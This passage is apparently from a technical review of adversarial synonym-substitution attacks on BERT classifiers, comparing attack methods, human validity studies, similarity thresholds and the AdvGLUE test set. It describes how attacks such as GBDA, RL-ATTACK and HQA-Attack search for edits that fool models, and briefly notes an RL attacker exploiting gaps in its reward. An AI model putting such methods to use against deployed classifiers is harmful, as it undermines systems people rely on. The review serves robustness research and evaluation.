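| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen MR sentences. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them, and TFAdjusted fooled it on only one. In that sentence about a film, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits".

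To see which limit mattered most, they removed one at a time:

| Limits in use | SNLI | MNLI | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.2% | 14.3% | 10.6% | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| No grammar check | 9.0% | 15.4% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| No sentence threshold | 31.2% | 44.4% | 28.7% | 22.9% | 45.0% |
| No word threshold | 69.8% | 82.7% | 52.9% | 74.6% | 87.1% |

Most of the drop in attack success comes from the word threshold. Without it, the attack still succeeded on 70% of SNLI examples, even though every edit had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. Requiring high sentence similarity alone is therefore a weak safeguard, as BAE's ratings also suggest.

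Acceptable edits could fool BERT more often than TFAdjusted's success rate suggests. Hauser and colleagues object that workers also accepted some edits with scores well below these thresholds, all of which TFAdjusted rejects. It also uses TextFooler's search, which can miss combinations that a more thorough search would find. However, some of the successes may be bad edits, since an average rating of about 4 doesn't rule them out.

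### Other ways to tighten the limits

Hauser and colleagues tried less extreme thresholds. They also prevented TextFooler's drift by making its sentence check compare each edited text with the original. The last two columns give the success rates after the extra training described below.

| Word threshold | USE threshold | AG News | Yelp | AG News, extra training | Yelp, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
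| 0.5 | 0.878, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% | 55.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

The first row is TextFooler as TextAttack runs it. The sentence check has little effect in this version, since removing it raised the success rate by less than four points on AG News and one on Yelp. Comparing each edited sentence with the original instead of the previous version, at the same threshold, cut the rate by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. Most of TextFooler's successes on AG News therefore depended on moving away from the original in small steps.

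The other attacks had no limit on word similarity. When Hauser and colleagues added TextFooler's fairly loose limit, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, success rates on AG News fell from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE.

Even strict limits let some bad edits through. Chiang and Lee tested whether the cosine between two word vectors can separate true synonyms from other replacements. The cosine separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it tended to rank inflected forms of the same word above true synonyms. Raising the word-similarity threshold therefore favours changes such as "film" to "films". TFAdjusted made this edit in the review where the writer recommends skipping the film and buying the Philip Glass soundtrack.

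LanguageTool doesn't reliably catch the grammatical errors that result. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form in 1,039 correct AG News sentences, and LanguageTool detected 0.97 errors per sentence. TFAdjusted's developers relied on LanguageTool, so their count of no new grammatical errors means only that the tool detected none.

### The defence by Hauser and colleagues

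Attacks often succeed with words that BERT rarely saw in fine-tuning. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurs 736 times in the training set, while the median replacement occurs only 18 times. Hauser and colleagues tested whether some familiarity with such words would help, using a defence with two steps:

1. During fine-tuning, a program uses gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text and swaps them for random neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, favouring the less similar ones. BERT trains on both the original and the altered text.
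2. When BERT classifies a text, the program makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, and adds up BERT's scores for each label across the copies.

The first step, the extra training in the table above, cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Adding the second step lowered the rates to 3.9% and 4.4%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one point.

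The last figures are probably too optimistic, because the attack searched for its edits without facing the second step. An attacker who could query the whole system might find edits that survive the vote. Hauser and colleagues think this would be difficult because the random replacements make the search less reliable, but they did not test it.

The extra training also took much less time than generating adversarial examples during fine-tuning. On AG News, it took five and a half hours instead of 160, although the slower method gave better protection, with an attack success rate of 34.5%. On Yelp, the extra training gave better protection, but Hauser and colleagues had to stop the slower method before it finished.

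These results suggest that unfamiliar words explain many of BERT's errors, but they don't show that the attacks were invalid. If a reader can still see that a review is negative, BERT was wrong to call it positive, even if extra training would have prevented the mistake.

### Later checks

Newer attacks haven't clearly solved the problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that replaces and removes words. Human judges found that 7% of its fact-checking examples preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of these examples targeted a version of RoBERTa that had been through adversarial training, so the attack may have needed heavier edits than usual.

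Some researchers now use language models as judges. *LBA* (2026) compares hard-label attacks on BERT and asks GPT-4o to classify the sentences before and after editing. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly, but appears to have managed only 61% to 66% of the edited ones, depending on the attack. Its accuracy fell less on AG News, from 89.4% on the originals to between 76% and 82% for three of the attacks. This fits the idea that a topic is harder to change by accident than a sentiment. But an edit that fools BERT might also fool GPT-4o, so these figures could overstate how often the attacks change the correct label.

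Attacks can produce better edits when their settings or replacement words are chosen carefully. In *PromptRobust* (2023), the researchers tuned each attack's settings to preserve meaning, and five volunteers then accepted at least 85% of the edited texts, though these were instructions to language models rather than inputs to a classifier. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a large language model to choose the replacement words, and reports that both people and GPT-4 rated its edits higher than those of older attacks.

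An edit can also fail by making the text ambiguous. In the manual check for *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, nearly all the claims that lost their original label had become ambiguous, and only a tiny share had switched between true and false.

### Entailment and paraphrase pairs

None of the three most critical studies (Morris et al., Hauser et al., and Dyrmishi et al.) asked people to rate entailment or paraphrase pairs. For paraphrase detection, the main human evidence is Shi and Huang's study of shared-word edits. Their attack changes both sentences together, so the results are weak evidence about synonym attacks that change only one.

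For entailment, the estimate that 96% of TextFooler's successes are invalid is probably too high, even by Hauser and colleagues' standard. TextFooler changes only about one and a half words in an SNLI hypothesis. If half of its successes changed one word and half changed two, (24% + 5.8%) / 2 = 15% of them would be valid under their formula, assuming that people accept edits to hypotheses as often as edits to news and reviews. At a success rate of 95.5%, TextFooler would then have valid successes on about 14% of the pairs BERT originally got right.

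There are now four rough estimates of how often TextFooler's kind of attack succeeds against BERT on SNLI once the edits have to meet a stricter standard:

| Basis for the estimate | Standard | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own study | Judges give the original and edited pair the same label | About 81% |
| Zheng and Zhu's test of TextFooler | Most crowdworkers choose the intended label | 34.5% |
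| Hauser and colleagues' formula | Every edit preserves the meaning | About 14% |
| TFAdjusted | Edits pass strict automatic limits | 7.2% |

The lower two figures concern meaning. The TFAdjusted limits come from ratings of reviews, so nobody has checked that they suit entailment. They may reject many harmless edits and accept some that change the correct label, such as replacing a word with a more specific one.

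The top two figures both concern labels but differ widely. TextFooler's figure comes from two judges and 100 examples. Zheng and Zhu's figure counts both edits that failed to fool BERT and edits that changed the label, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from bad edits. In BERT-Attack's study on MNLI, human accuracy fell by 20 points, which suggests that lost labels are a real problem in entailment but affect a minority of the edited pairs.

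## How can success and similarity be weighed against each other?

Stricter limits on edits prevent most of an attack's successes, so a success rate means little without the corresponding similarity. One attack is clearly better than another if it succeeds more often at the same similarity, or equally often at a higher one. Published comparisons seldom hold either quantity fixed, partly because attacks incorporate success and similarity into their searches differently.

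### Three formulations

With F for the target model, x for the original text and y for its correct label, an attack can look for its edited text x′ in three ways:

- Threshold: find an x′ with F(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε
- Weighted sum: minimise ℓ(x′) + λ × (1 − Sim(x, x′))
- Success first: among all x′ with F(x′) ≠ y, find the one with the highest Sim(x, x′)

Here ℓ is a loss that shrinks as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and λ sets how heavily lost similarity is penalised. TextFooler and BERT-Attack use thresholds, while Maheshwary and colleagues' hard-label attack gives success priority over similarity.

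The three can pick different edits of the same text. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.95, and the attacker can choose between three edits:

| Edit | Probability of the correct label | Fall in probability | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

A and B fool the classifier, but C doesn't. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, B is the only success, and with a threshold of 0.7 there are none. The success-first rule also selects B. The weighted score α × fall + (1 − α) × similarity is highest for C when α is below about 0.52 and for A when α is above that. It is never highest for B, even though B is the more similar of the two successful edits.

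With a perfect search, the threshold and success-first formulations would give the same information, because an attack can succeed at threshold ε exactly when the most similar successful edit scores at least ε. One run of a success-first attack can therefore estimate success at every threshold, whereas a threshold attack has to run again for each one.

### GBDA

The weighted sum suits gradient descent, which improves a solution in many small steps. Text doesn't allow small steps, since there is nothing halfway between "camel" and "animal". Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, get round this with GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which searches for a table of probabilities instead of a text:

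1. The table has a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a 20-token text needs about 610,000 entries. The starting values give each original token a probability of 84% or 99%, depending on a setting.
2. GBDA adds random noise to each row and converts it into a mixture, such as 70% "camel" and 30% "animal". BERT normally looks up one vector per token, but GBDA feeds it the weighted average of the two vectors. These weights can change gradually, so the attack can compute gradients.
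3. A hundred steps of gradient descent adjust the table to reduce the loss below.
4. GBDA draws real texts from the finished table, up to 100 of them, until one fools the model.

The loss has three terms:

L = ℓ_margin + λ_lm × NLL + λ_sim × (1 − R)

NLL measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so the second term penalises clumsy wording. R is the recall version of BERTScore that gives rare words more weight. Guo and colleagues set λ_lm to 1 and used held-out data to choose λ_sim between 20 and 200.

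The first term falls to zero once a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by a margin κ. Further damage can't lower it any more, so the remaining steps can improve similarity and fluency. This partly fixes the problem with edit B above. But the smallest κ tested was 3, which requires the wrong label to be about 20 (e³) times as probable as the correct one. GBDA therefore still optimizes for more damage than is needed to change the answer.

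The white-box version of the attack uses BERT's gradients, while the transfer version prepares the table on GPT-2 and then tries up to 1,000 samples on BERT. The results table covers BERT on matched MNLI, where its accuracy was 84.6% before the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy after | USE score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, white-box | 7.1% / 10.2% | 0.87 / 0.92 | – |
| GBDA, transfer | 2.3% / 10.8% | 0.75 / 0.79 | 37 / 133 |
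| BERT-Attack | 7.9% / 11.9% | 0.55 / 0.68 | 19 / 44 |
| TextFooler | 9.6% / 25.3% | 0.57 / 0.65 | 78 / 152 |
| BAE | 25.4% / 36.2% | 0.88 / 0.88 | 68 / 120 |

The first figure in each cell is very probably for edited hypotheses and the second for edited premises, because the BERT-Attack and TextFooler figures match those that Li, Ma and colleagues published for those two cases. On hypotheses, white-box GBDA was about as effective as BERT-Attack, with much higher similarity to the original. The matching figures also suggest that the rows for the older attacks come from earlier papers, so the comparison may mix different copies of BERT and different methods of computing similarity.

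The two versions of GBDA show the trade-off between success and similarity. On hypotheses, the transfer version left BERT with lower accuracy than the white-box version did, but its edits were less similar to the originals. The transfer version's query count includes only queries to BERT, not the roughly 1,000 sampled inputs (100 steps with 10 samples each) that GPT-2 processed beforehand to prepare each table.

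Guo and colleagues also varied λ_sim in transfer attacks on AG News. Raising it from 10 to 50 made the edits milder, but the attack then needed more queries to lower the model's accuracy to a given level. The best weight depends on the data. *TextGrad* (2022), which compares GBDA with another gradient-based attack, uses a λ_sim of 50 for MNLI and reports that a small weight produced very low-quality examples on some other datasets.

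Even when GBDA's edits score high on similarity, they may change the correct entailment label. Guo and colleagues print three successful attacks on MNLI. In one, the premise says that pesticide levels should stay within official criteria "where available", and the hypothesis says there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and BERT's answer went from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably right for the new sentence. Another edit changed "a living desert camel" to "a living desert animal" in a contradictory hypothesis. A more general word can remove a contradiction, so the original label is also in doubt here.

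### RL-ATTACK

RL-ATTACK (2026) uses a weighted sum to train an attacker, not to choose a particular edit. Chen and colleagues start from a pre-trained BERT that proposes replacement tokens, and they adjust only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from a numerical reward. The attacker replaces tokens at random positions, submits the text to the target, and receives:

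r = α × r_adv + (1 − α) × r_sem

The first part, r_adv, is the fall in the probability of the correct label, and r_sem is the USE similarity. An unchanged text scores 1 − α, which limits how small α can usefully be. With α = 0.5, an unchanged text scores 0.5, while an edit that lowers the probability by 0.5 and has a similarity of 0.45 scores only 0.475.

For the entailment results, however, Chen and colleagues set α to 1, which switches the similarity term off. The search at attack time doesn't check similarity either. It deletes each token in turn to rank them by influence, then tries up to 40 proposals at each of the top three positions until the answer changes. The three-token limit is the main thing keeping the edited text close to the original. Chen and colleagues report that tuning the training settings for entailment made no notable difference, but they give no entailment results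 for other values of α, so the effect of the similarity term there is unknown.

These are the results on SNLI, with only the hypothesis edited:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Accuracy after | USE score | Queries | Tokens or words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | Probabilities | 2.03% | 0.65 | 13 | 5.1% |
| The same attacker, untrained | Probabilities | 5.73% | 0.60 | 18 | 6.0% |
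| TextFooler | Probabilities | 4.00% | 0.45 | 60 | 18.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Probabilities | 5.73% | 0.40 | 16 | 12.4% |
| SSPAttack | Label only | 1.30% | 0.54 | 1,000 | 15.9% |
| HQA-Attack | Label only | 1.30% | 0.54 | 1,000 | 15.9% |
| TextHoaxer | Label only | 1.30% | 0.39 | 1,000 | 16.6% |
| LeapAttack | Label only | 1.30% | 0.35 | 1,000 | 19.9% |

On MNLI, RL-ATTACK left BERT with 0.90% accuracy on the matched set and 0.80% on the mismatched set, at similarities of 0.70 and 0.73.

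Several of the comparisons that show RL-ATTACK ahead of TextFooler and BERT-Attack on every measure don't hold up. The clearest problem is the share of changed tokens. A successful attack has to change at least one token, which is already 12.5% of an eight-word hypothesis, so RL-ATTACK's average of 5.1% is only possible if the count includes the premise. SNLI pairs average about 22 tokens, so 5.1% is a little over one token. On the same basis, TextFooler's one and a half words are about 7% and BERT-Attack's single word is about 4.5%, so RL-ATTACK changes about as much text as BERT-Attack.

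The RL-ATTACK paper doesn't state whether its USE score covers the premise as well as the hypothesis. Including the unchanged premise would raise the score. But TextFooler's edits to MR sentences, which are nearly as long as a whole SNLI pair, averaged 0.65 with about three words changed. Changing one token in a text that long should give a score above 0.65, so RL-ATTACK's score may well cover only the hypothesis. If so, its advantage in similarity could be real.

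The table also appears to contain a copying error. It gives an accuracy of 5.73% after BERT-Attack on SNLI, but Li, Ma and colleagues reported 7.4%. The other figures in the row match theirs, and 5.73% is also the result for the untrained attacker, so the number was probably copied from that row. On mismatched MNLI, the table gives the percentage of words BERT-Attack changed as 4.6%, but the figure in the original paper is 8.0%.

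The untrained attacker is a better comparison because it uses the same search and rules as the trained one. Training the attacker lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI by another 3.7 points and raised similarity from 0.60 to 0.65, even though the reward didn't include similarity. This is probably because better proposals change BERT's answer with fewer edits. But most of the drop in accuracy comes from the search and the loose rules, since the untrained attacker already left BERT with under 6% accuracy.

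RL-ATTACK can also make edits that a synonym attack can't. In one example, it replaces the full stop at the end of a hypothesis with the letter "g", producing "peopleg". BERT's answer changes from entailment, at 92% confidence, to neutral, at 58%. A reader would see a typing error and keep the label, so BERT's new answer is wrong. But this mistake is about spelling and shows little about how BERT handles synonyms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they set no explicit limit on grammar, and they don't report how many of their successes depend on edits like this.

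### Rewards that enforce limits

A weighted sum lets a large enough fall in confidence make up for any loss of similarity. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, prevent this by giving a reward of zero to any text that breaks a limit. They train a paraphrasing model to attack sentiment classifiers, and a paraphrase has to meet five conditions:

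- An entailment model gives a probability below 0.2 that it contradicts the original.
- The cosine between the two sentence vectors is at least 0.8.
- A language model judges it acceptable English with a probability of at least 0.5.
- Its length is within 30 characters of the original's.
- It doesn't add a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end.

Roth and colleagues added the last two by trial and error, after the model had earned the reward in undesirable ways, such as softening a review with "however". An attacker trained on any automatic score can learn to exploit gaps in that score.

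The first condition is meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but it suits sentiment better than entailment. Changing "kid" to "girl" in a hypothesis would meet the condition, although it can turn an entailment into a neutral pair. A check for entailment attacks would have to compare the edited hypothesis with the premise, which is as hard to automate as checking an edited paraphrase pair.

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT*, also use a reward, which favours high similarity and few queries. They report significantly higher similarity than earlier attacks at comparable success rates, and their evidence includes human ratings and automatic scores.

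### Attacks that start from a success

The four hard-label attacks in the SNLI table all leave BERT with exactly 1.30% accuracy. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that hard-label attacks of this type begin by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the model's answer changes. If this succeeds, every later step keeps the text wrongly classified, and if it fails, the attack ends. The accuracy after the attack therefore depends only on this first stage, which all four methods share, and they differ only in how close to the original they bring the text afterwards.

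For example, HQA-Attack's random stage might turn the SNLI sentence "The boys are in band uniforms" into "The guys are in orchestra garment", causing BERT to misclassify the pair.

1. The attack tries putting each original word back. Restoring "uniforms" would make BERT right again, so "garment" stays for now.
2. Among the restorations that keep BERT wrong, it makes the one that raises the similarity most, then repeats the process. Once "boys" and "band" are back, only "garment" differs from the original.
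3. It samples five synonyms for the remaining position and keeps the most similar sentence that still fools BERT.
4. It compares the similarity scores of five more synonyms to estimate which direction in the space of word vectors brings the sentence closer to the original. It then picks a synonym in that direction that still fools BERT.
5. It repeats the whole cycle until it runs out of queries or rounds, and returns the most similar text it has found.

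The similarity scores cost no queries, because the attacker can compute them without the target model.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on a convolutional network, the attack's random first stage changed 43.5% of the words in AG News items, and the altered texts had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals. The finished attack changed 8.8% of the words, with a similarity of 0.83. Without the step that restores original words, similarity was still 0.80, but the attack changed 16.5% of the words.

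An after-attack accuracy of 1.30% means that, when no minimum similarity is required, some combination of nearby words fools BERT on almost every SNLI example. Because HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack all succeed on the same examples, they differ only in similarity to the original. On that score, HQA-Attack (0.54) is clearly better than TextHoaxer (0.39) and LeapAttack (0.35).

HQA-Attack also does better than TextFooler on both accuracy (1.3% against 4.0%) and similarity (0.54 against 0.45), without seeing any probabilities. But it was allowed up to 1,000 queries per example, while TextFooler used 60 on average.

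The comparison with RL-ATTACK is less clear. RL-ATTACK's accuracy is 0.73 points higher, but that figure has a standard error of 0.54, so the difference could easily be chance. Its higher similarity and its 13 queries count in its favour, but the 13 exclude every query that Chen and colleagues made to the same BERT classifier while training the attacker. They regard these training queries as a minor cost because their targets are cheap to run, but the queries would matter more to an attacker who had to pay for each one or risked detection.

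### Small query budgets

With few queries, a random start can be wasteful, because the attack has to spend many of them undoing its own changes. *PivotAttack* (2026) starts from the original text instead. It looks for a small set of words S that holds the model's answer in place, which it measures as

p(S) = the share of altered texts in which the answer stays the same, when the words in S are kept and others change at random

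In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" gave the highest p of any single word but fell short of the required level, while keeping both "great" and "character" reached it. The attack then replaces these words with near-synonyms. To reduce the number of queries, it uses a multi-armed bandit method, which takes more samples for the word sets whose p is still uncertain and might turn out to be the highest.

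With a budget of 100 queries per example, *PivotAttack* compares eight hard-label attacks on BERT. The table shows four of them.

| Attack | SNLI: success rate | Words changed | MNLI matched: success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 25.8% | 7.9% | 47.7% | 7.7% |
| HyGloadAttack | 25.5% | 8.8% | 46.5% | 7.7% |
| LeapAttack | 24.4% | 7.6% | 43.1% | 7.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 23.6% | 7.7% | 42.2% | 7.2% |

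LeapAttack and TextHoaxer succeed on about a quarter of SNLI examples here, although they reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.3% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The tests here use a smaller budget and cap the share of changed words, and the cap may matter more.

All eight attacks are reported to change between 7.6% and 8.8% of the words on SNLI, which is less than one word of an average hypothesis. Either the count includes the premise, or the attacks only succeeded on long hypotheses, where one changed word is a small enough share. The second explanation would also explain why eight quite different methods all succeed on 22% to 26% of SNLI examples, and why all do much better on MNLI, where hypotheses are longer. A fixed cap of 10%, which *PivotAttack* uses in one of its tests on reviews, would rule out any change to a hypothesis of fewer than ten words.

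On SNLI, PivotAttack leads HyGloadAttack by only 0.3 points and LimeAttack by 0.5, too little to rank them with confidence. The entailment results also lack similarity scores, so PivotAttack could be leading because its edits are less similar to the original text.

### Search methods under equal constraints

An attack's success rate depends on both its search method and its constraints, and a paper that introduces a new attack usually changes both. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an older attack with a genetic algorithm had achieved. Morris and colleagues point out that the older attack was also stricter about replacement words, with a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.5. They therefore ran both searches with the same constraints, against BERT on MR:

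| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. Changing the search method moved the success rate by 1 to 4 points, compared with about 80 points for changing the constraints. The genetic search needed at least 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's greedy search, so an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries might prefer the greedy search.

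Yoo and colleagues (2020) compared a wider range of search methods, with the same strict limits for all of them. A replacement had to have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the original word and the same part of speech, and the edited text needed a BERTScore of at least 0.9. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, extended this comparison by adding some deliberately crude methods and a version without these limits, in which the attack could use any of the 50 nearest words. These are their results for BERT on SNLI:

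| Search method | Success with limits | Queries | Success without limits | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best change at any position | 19.9% | 7 | 100.0% | 422 |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 20.1% | 18 | 100.0% | 739 |
| Greedy with word ranking by deletion | 18.7% | 26 | 100.0% | 85 |
| Genetic algorithm | 19.7% | 1,329 | 99.9% | 999 |
| Random position, random word | 10.1% | 3 | 70.0% | 6 |
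| Random position, least similar allowed word | 11.6% | 3 | 81.0% | 5 |
| Random position, most similar word | 7.9% | 3 | 58.0% | 6 |

The proper search methods have almost the same success rates. Without limits they all succeed nearly every time, and with limits they all succeed on about a fifth of the examples. Berger and colleagues explain the second result by the number of candidates, which is too small for a better search method to help much. In the counter-fitted vectors, an average word has only 0.72 neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.9, and even words that have any such neighbours average only 2.63.

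The last two rows show how choosing more similar replacements affects the success rate. Both methods go through the positions in random order and differ only in which replacement they try. Without limits, always taking the least similar of the 50 words succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the most similar, a difference of 23 points.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the limits are too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Morris and colleagues chose a similar word threshold based on human ratings. Both can be right, because limits can be appropriate for validity and still be too strict to show differences between search methods. The unlimited setting is equally uninformative, because almost every method reaches 100% success. Intermediate limits would probably separate the methods better, but neither study tested them.

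### What to report

A fair comparison would use the same target model, editable sentence and candidate words for every attack. *TextGrad* partly does this by restricting all attacks to the hypothesis and allowing the query-based ones up to 2,000 queries each. A fair comparison would also count changed words and compute similarity over the same text, because a different denominator can easily make an attack look better, as the RL-ATTACK table shows.

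Success rates at several similarity thresholds are more informative than one success rate and one average similarity. Suppose two attacks fool the model on every example, with an average similarity of 0.54. In the first, every edit scores 0.54. In the second, half score 0.90 and half score 0.18. At a threshold of 0.8, the first attack has a success rate of 0% and the second 50%, but they would look equal in a table of averages. Hauser and colleagues come close to this kind of reporting with their results for TextFooler at different thresholds. Reporting these rates for success-first attacks would take almost no extra work, since every example already has a final similarity score.

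Each of these rates should also be reported with a query budget. Liu and colleagues tested budgets from 100 to 1,000 queries on text classification and found that as the budget grew, similarity rose and the share of changed words fell. An attack's similarity therefore depends partly on how many queries it can make. The budget should include queries made during training, and papers should state whether a query count is a limit, such as 1,000, or an average, such as 13.

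If attacks are ranked by success rate multiplied by average similarity, the ranking can depend on the similarity scale. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90% of examples with a cosine similarity of 0.5 each time, and attack B succeeds on 60% with a cosine similarity of 0.8 each time. The products are 0.45 for A and 0.48 for B, so B ranks higher. Converted to angular similarities, the cosines become 0.667 and 0.795, and the products become 0.60 for A and 0.48 for B, so A ranks higher. The weighted sums in GBDA and RL-ATTACK have the same weakness, because a given weight means something different on each scale.

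Multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that people judge valid avoids this problem, because both numbers are shares of examples. The product estimates how often the attack finds a valid adversarial example for an input the model originally classified correctly. Zheng and Zhu combine the two similarly in their success rates for entailment.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on MR, all four hard-label attacks, including HLGA by Maheshwary and colleagues, left BERT with 1.0% accuracy. If BERT started at 86.0%, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments, each attack succeeded on (86.0 − 1.0) / 86.0 = 98.8% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly. Ten volunteers then labelled 50 edited sentences from each attack.

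| Attack | Success rate | USE score | Labelled correctly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLGA | 98.8% | 0.63 | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| LeapAttack | 98.8% | 0.62 | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 98.8% | 0.67 | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 98.8% | 0.74 | 87.4% | 86.4% |

The attack with the highest similarity also kept the label most often, but the differences are small. HQA-Attack's similarity is 0.11 higher than HLGA's, but its product is only about 5 points higher, and with 50 sentences per attack, a gap that small could be due to chance.

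These products are probably too low, because they don't allow for the volunteers' mistakes, which the study doesn't report. If the volunteers erred as often as Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants, who mislabeled 11.2% of unedited reviews, then (0.874 − 0.112) / (0.888 − 0.112) = 98% of HQA-Attack's edits would have kept the label, and the product would be 97%. A study that asks people to label edited texts should therefore have them label the originals too.

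A combined rate should also be reported alongside the question the judges were asked, because the rate would probably have been much lower if these volunteers had been asked about meaning instead of sentiment.

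## How do BERT and later models score on edited examples that people have checked?

Most human studies rate an attack's output after the fact, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human judgement to filter it. They ran many attacks on tasks from the GLUE benchmark, kept the edited examples to which people still gave the original label, and published them as a fixed test set called AdvGLUE. Researchers can score a new model on AdvGLUE without running an attack. But the attacks used to build it targeted other models, so the score isn't a worst case for the new one.

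### Building AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE covers five tasks. SST-2 tests sentiment, QQP tests paraphrase, and the other three test forms of entailment. In MNLI, the model chooses among three labels. In QNLI, it decides whether a passage answers a question, and in RTE, it decides only whether one text entails another.

Wang and colleagues took their original texts from GLUE's development sets and attacked three models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. The test set has 4,978 examples of four kinds:

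- Word edits (51%) come from TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger's misspellings, SememePSO, which takes replacements from a knowledge base of word meanings, and CompAttack, a white-box mixture of these methods.
- Sentence rewrites (13%) change the syntax, for example by paraphrasing a sentence to fit a template.
- Distractions (20%) add irrelevant text, such as a random web address or "and true is true" at the end of a hypothesis.
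- Hand-written items (15%) come from older test sets. Many have no original, because people wrote them from scratch to fool a model or test one skill.

Word edits and rewrites had to pass several filters:

1. The example has to fool all three models.
2. A word attack may change at most 15% of the words. For rewrites, the filter keeps the versions with the highest BERTScore.
3. Five crowdworkers label the example, and at least four have to agree.
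4. The label they agree on has to be the original one.

Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to the distractions and hand-written items because they already considered them valid. The new human check therefore covers just under two thirds of the test set.

Some odd sentences pass the check. In the QQP question "What people who you've never met have influenced your life the most?", SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected". The edited question is still labeled a paraphrase of one about who has had the greatest influence on your life. The workers probably read "infected" as a mistake.

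### What the filters removed

The breakdown by Wang and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The table gives averages for the five word-level attacks, as shares of their successful examples. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Task | Didn't fool all three models | Changed too many words | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of those people saw |
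|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |

The automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the successful attacks before anyone read them. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid, so these removal rates are weak evidence of the edits' quality.

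The last column is more informative, but it probably overstates how many edits are bad. If an edit changes the correct label, all three models should change their answers, so such edits tend to pass the first filter. The human check was also strict. The same workers' majority vote matched the label on only 85% of unedited MNLI pairs and 95% of unedited SST-2 sentences, so at least 15% and 5% of these would have failed the check. Even allowing for this, people rejected far more edited examples than they would have originals, and more in MNLI than in SST-2.

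How often people rejected edited examples depended heavily on the type of edit. Of the MNLI examples that reached them, they rejected about 78% of TextFooler's and 80% of BERT-Attack's, but only 35% of TextBugger's, whose edits are mostly misspellings. Most of TextFooler's rejected examples were ambiguous. Fewer than four workers agreed on any label for about 58% of its examples, and workers agreed on a label other than the original for about 19%.

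### BERT's scores on the five tasks

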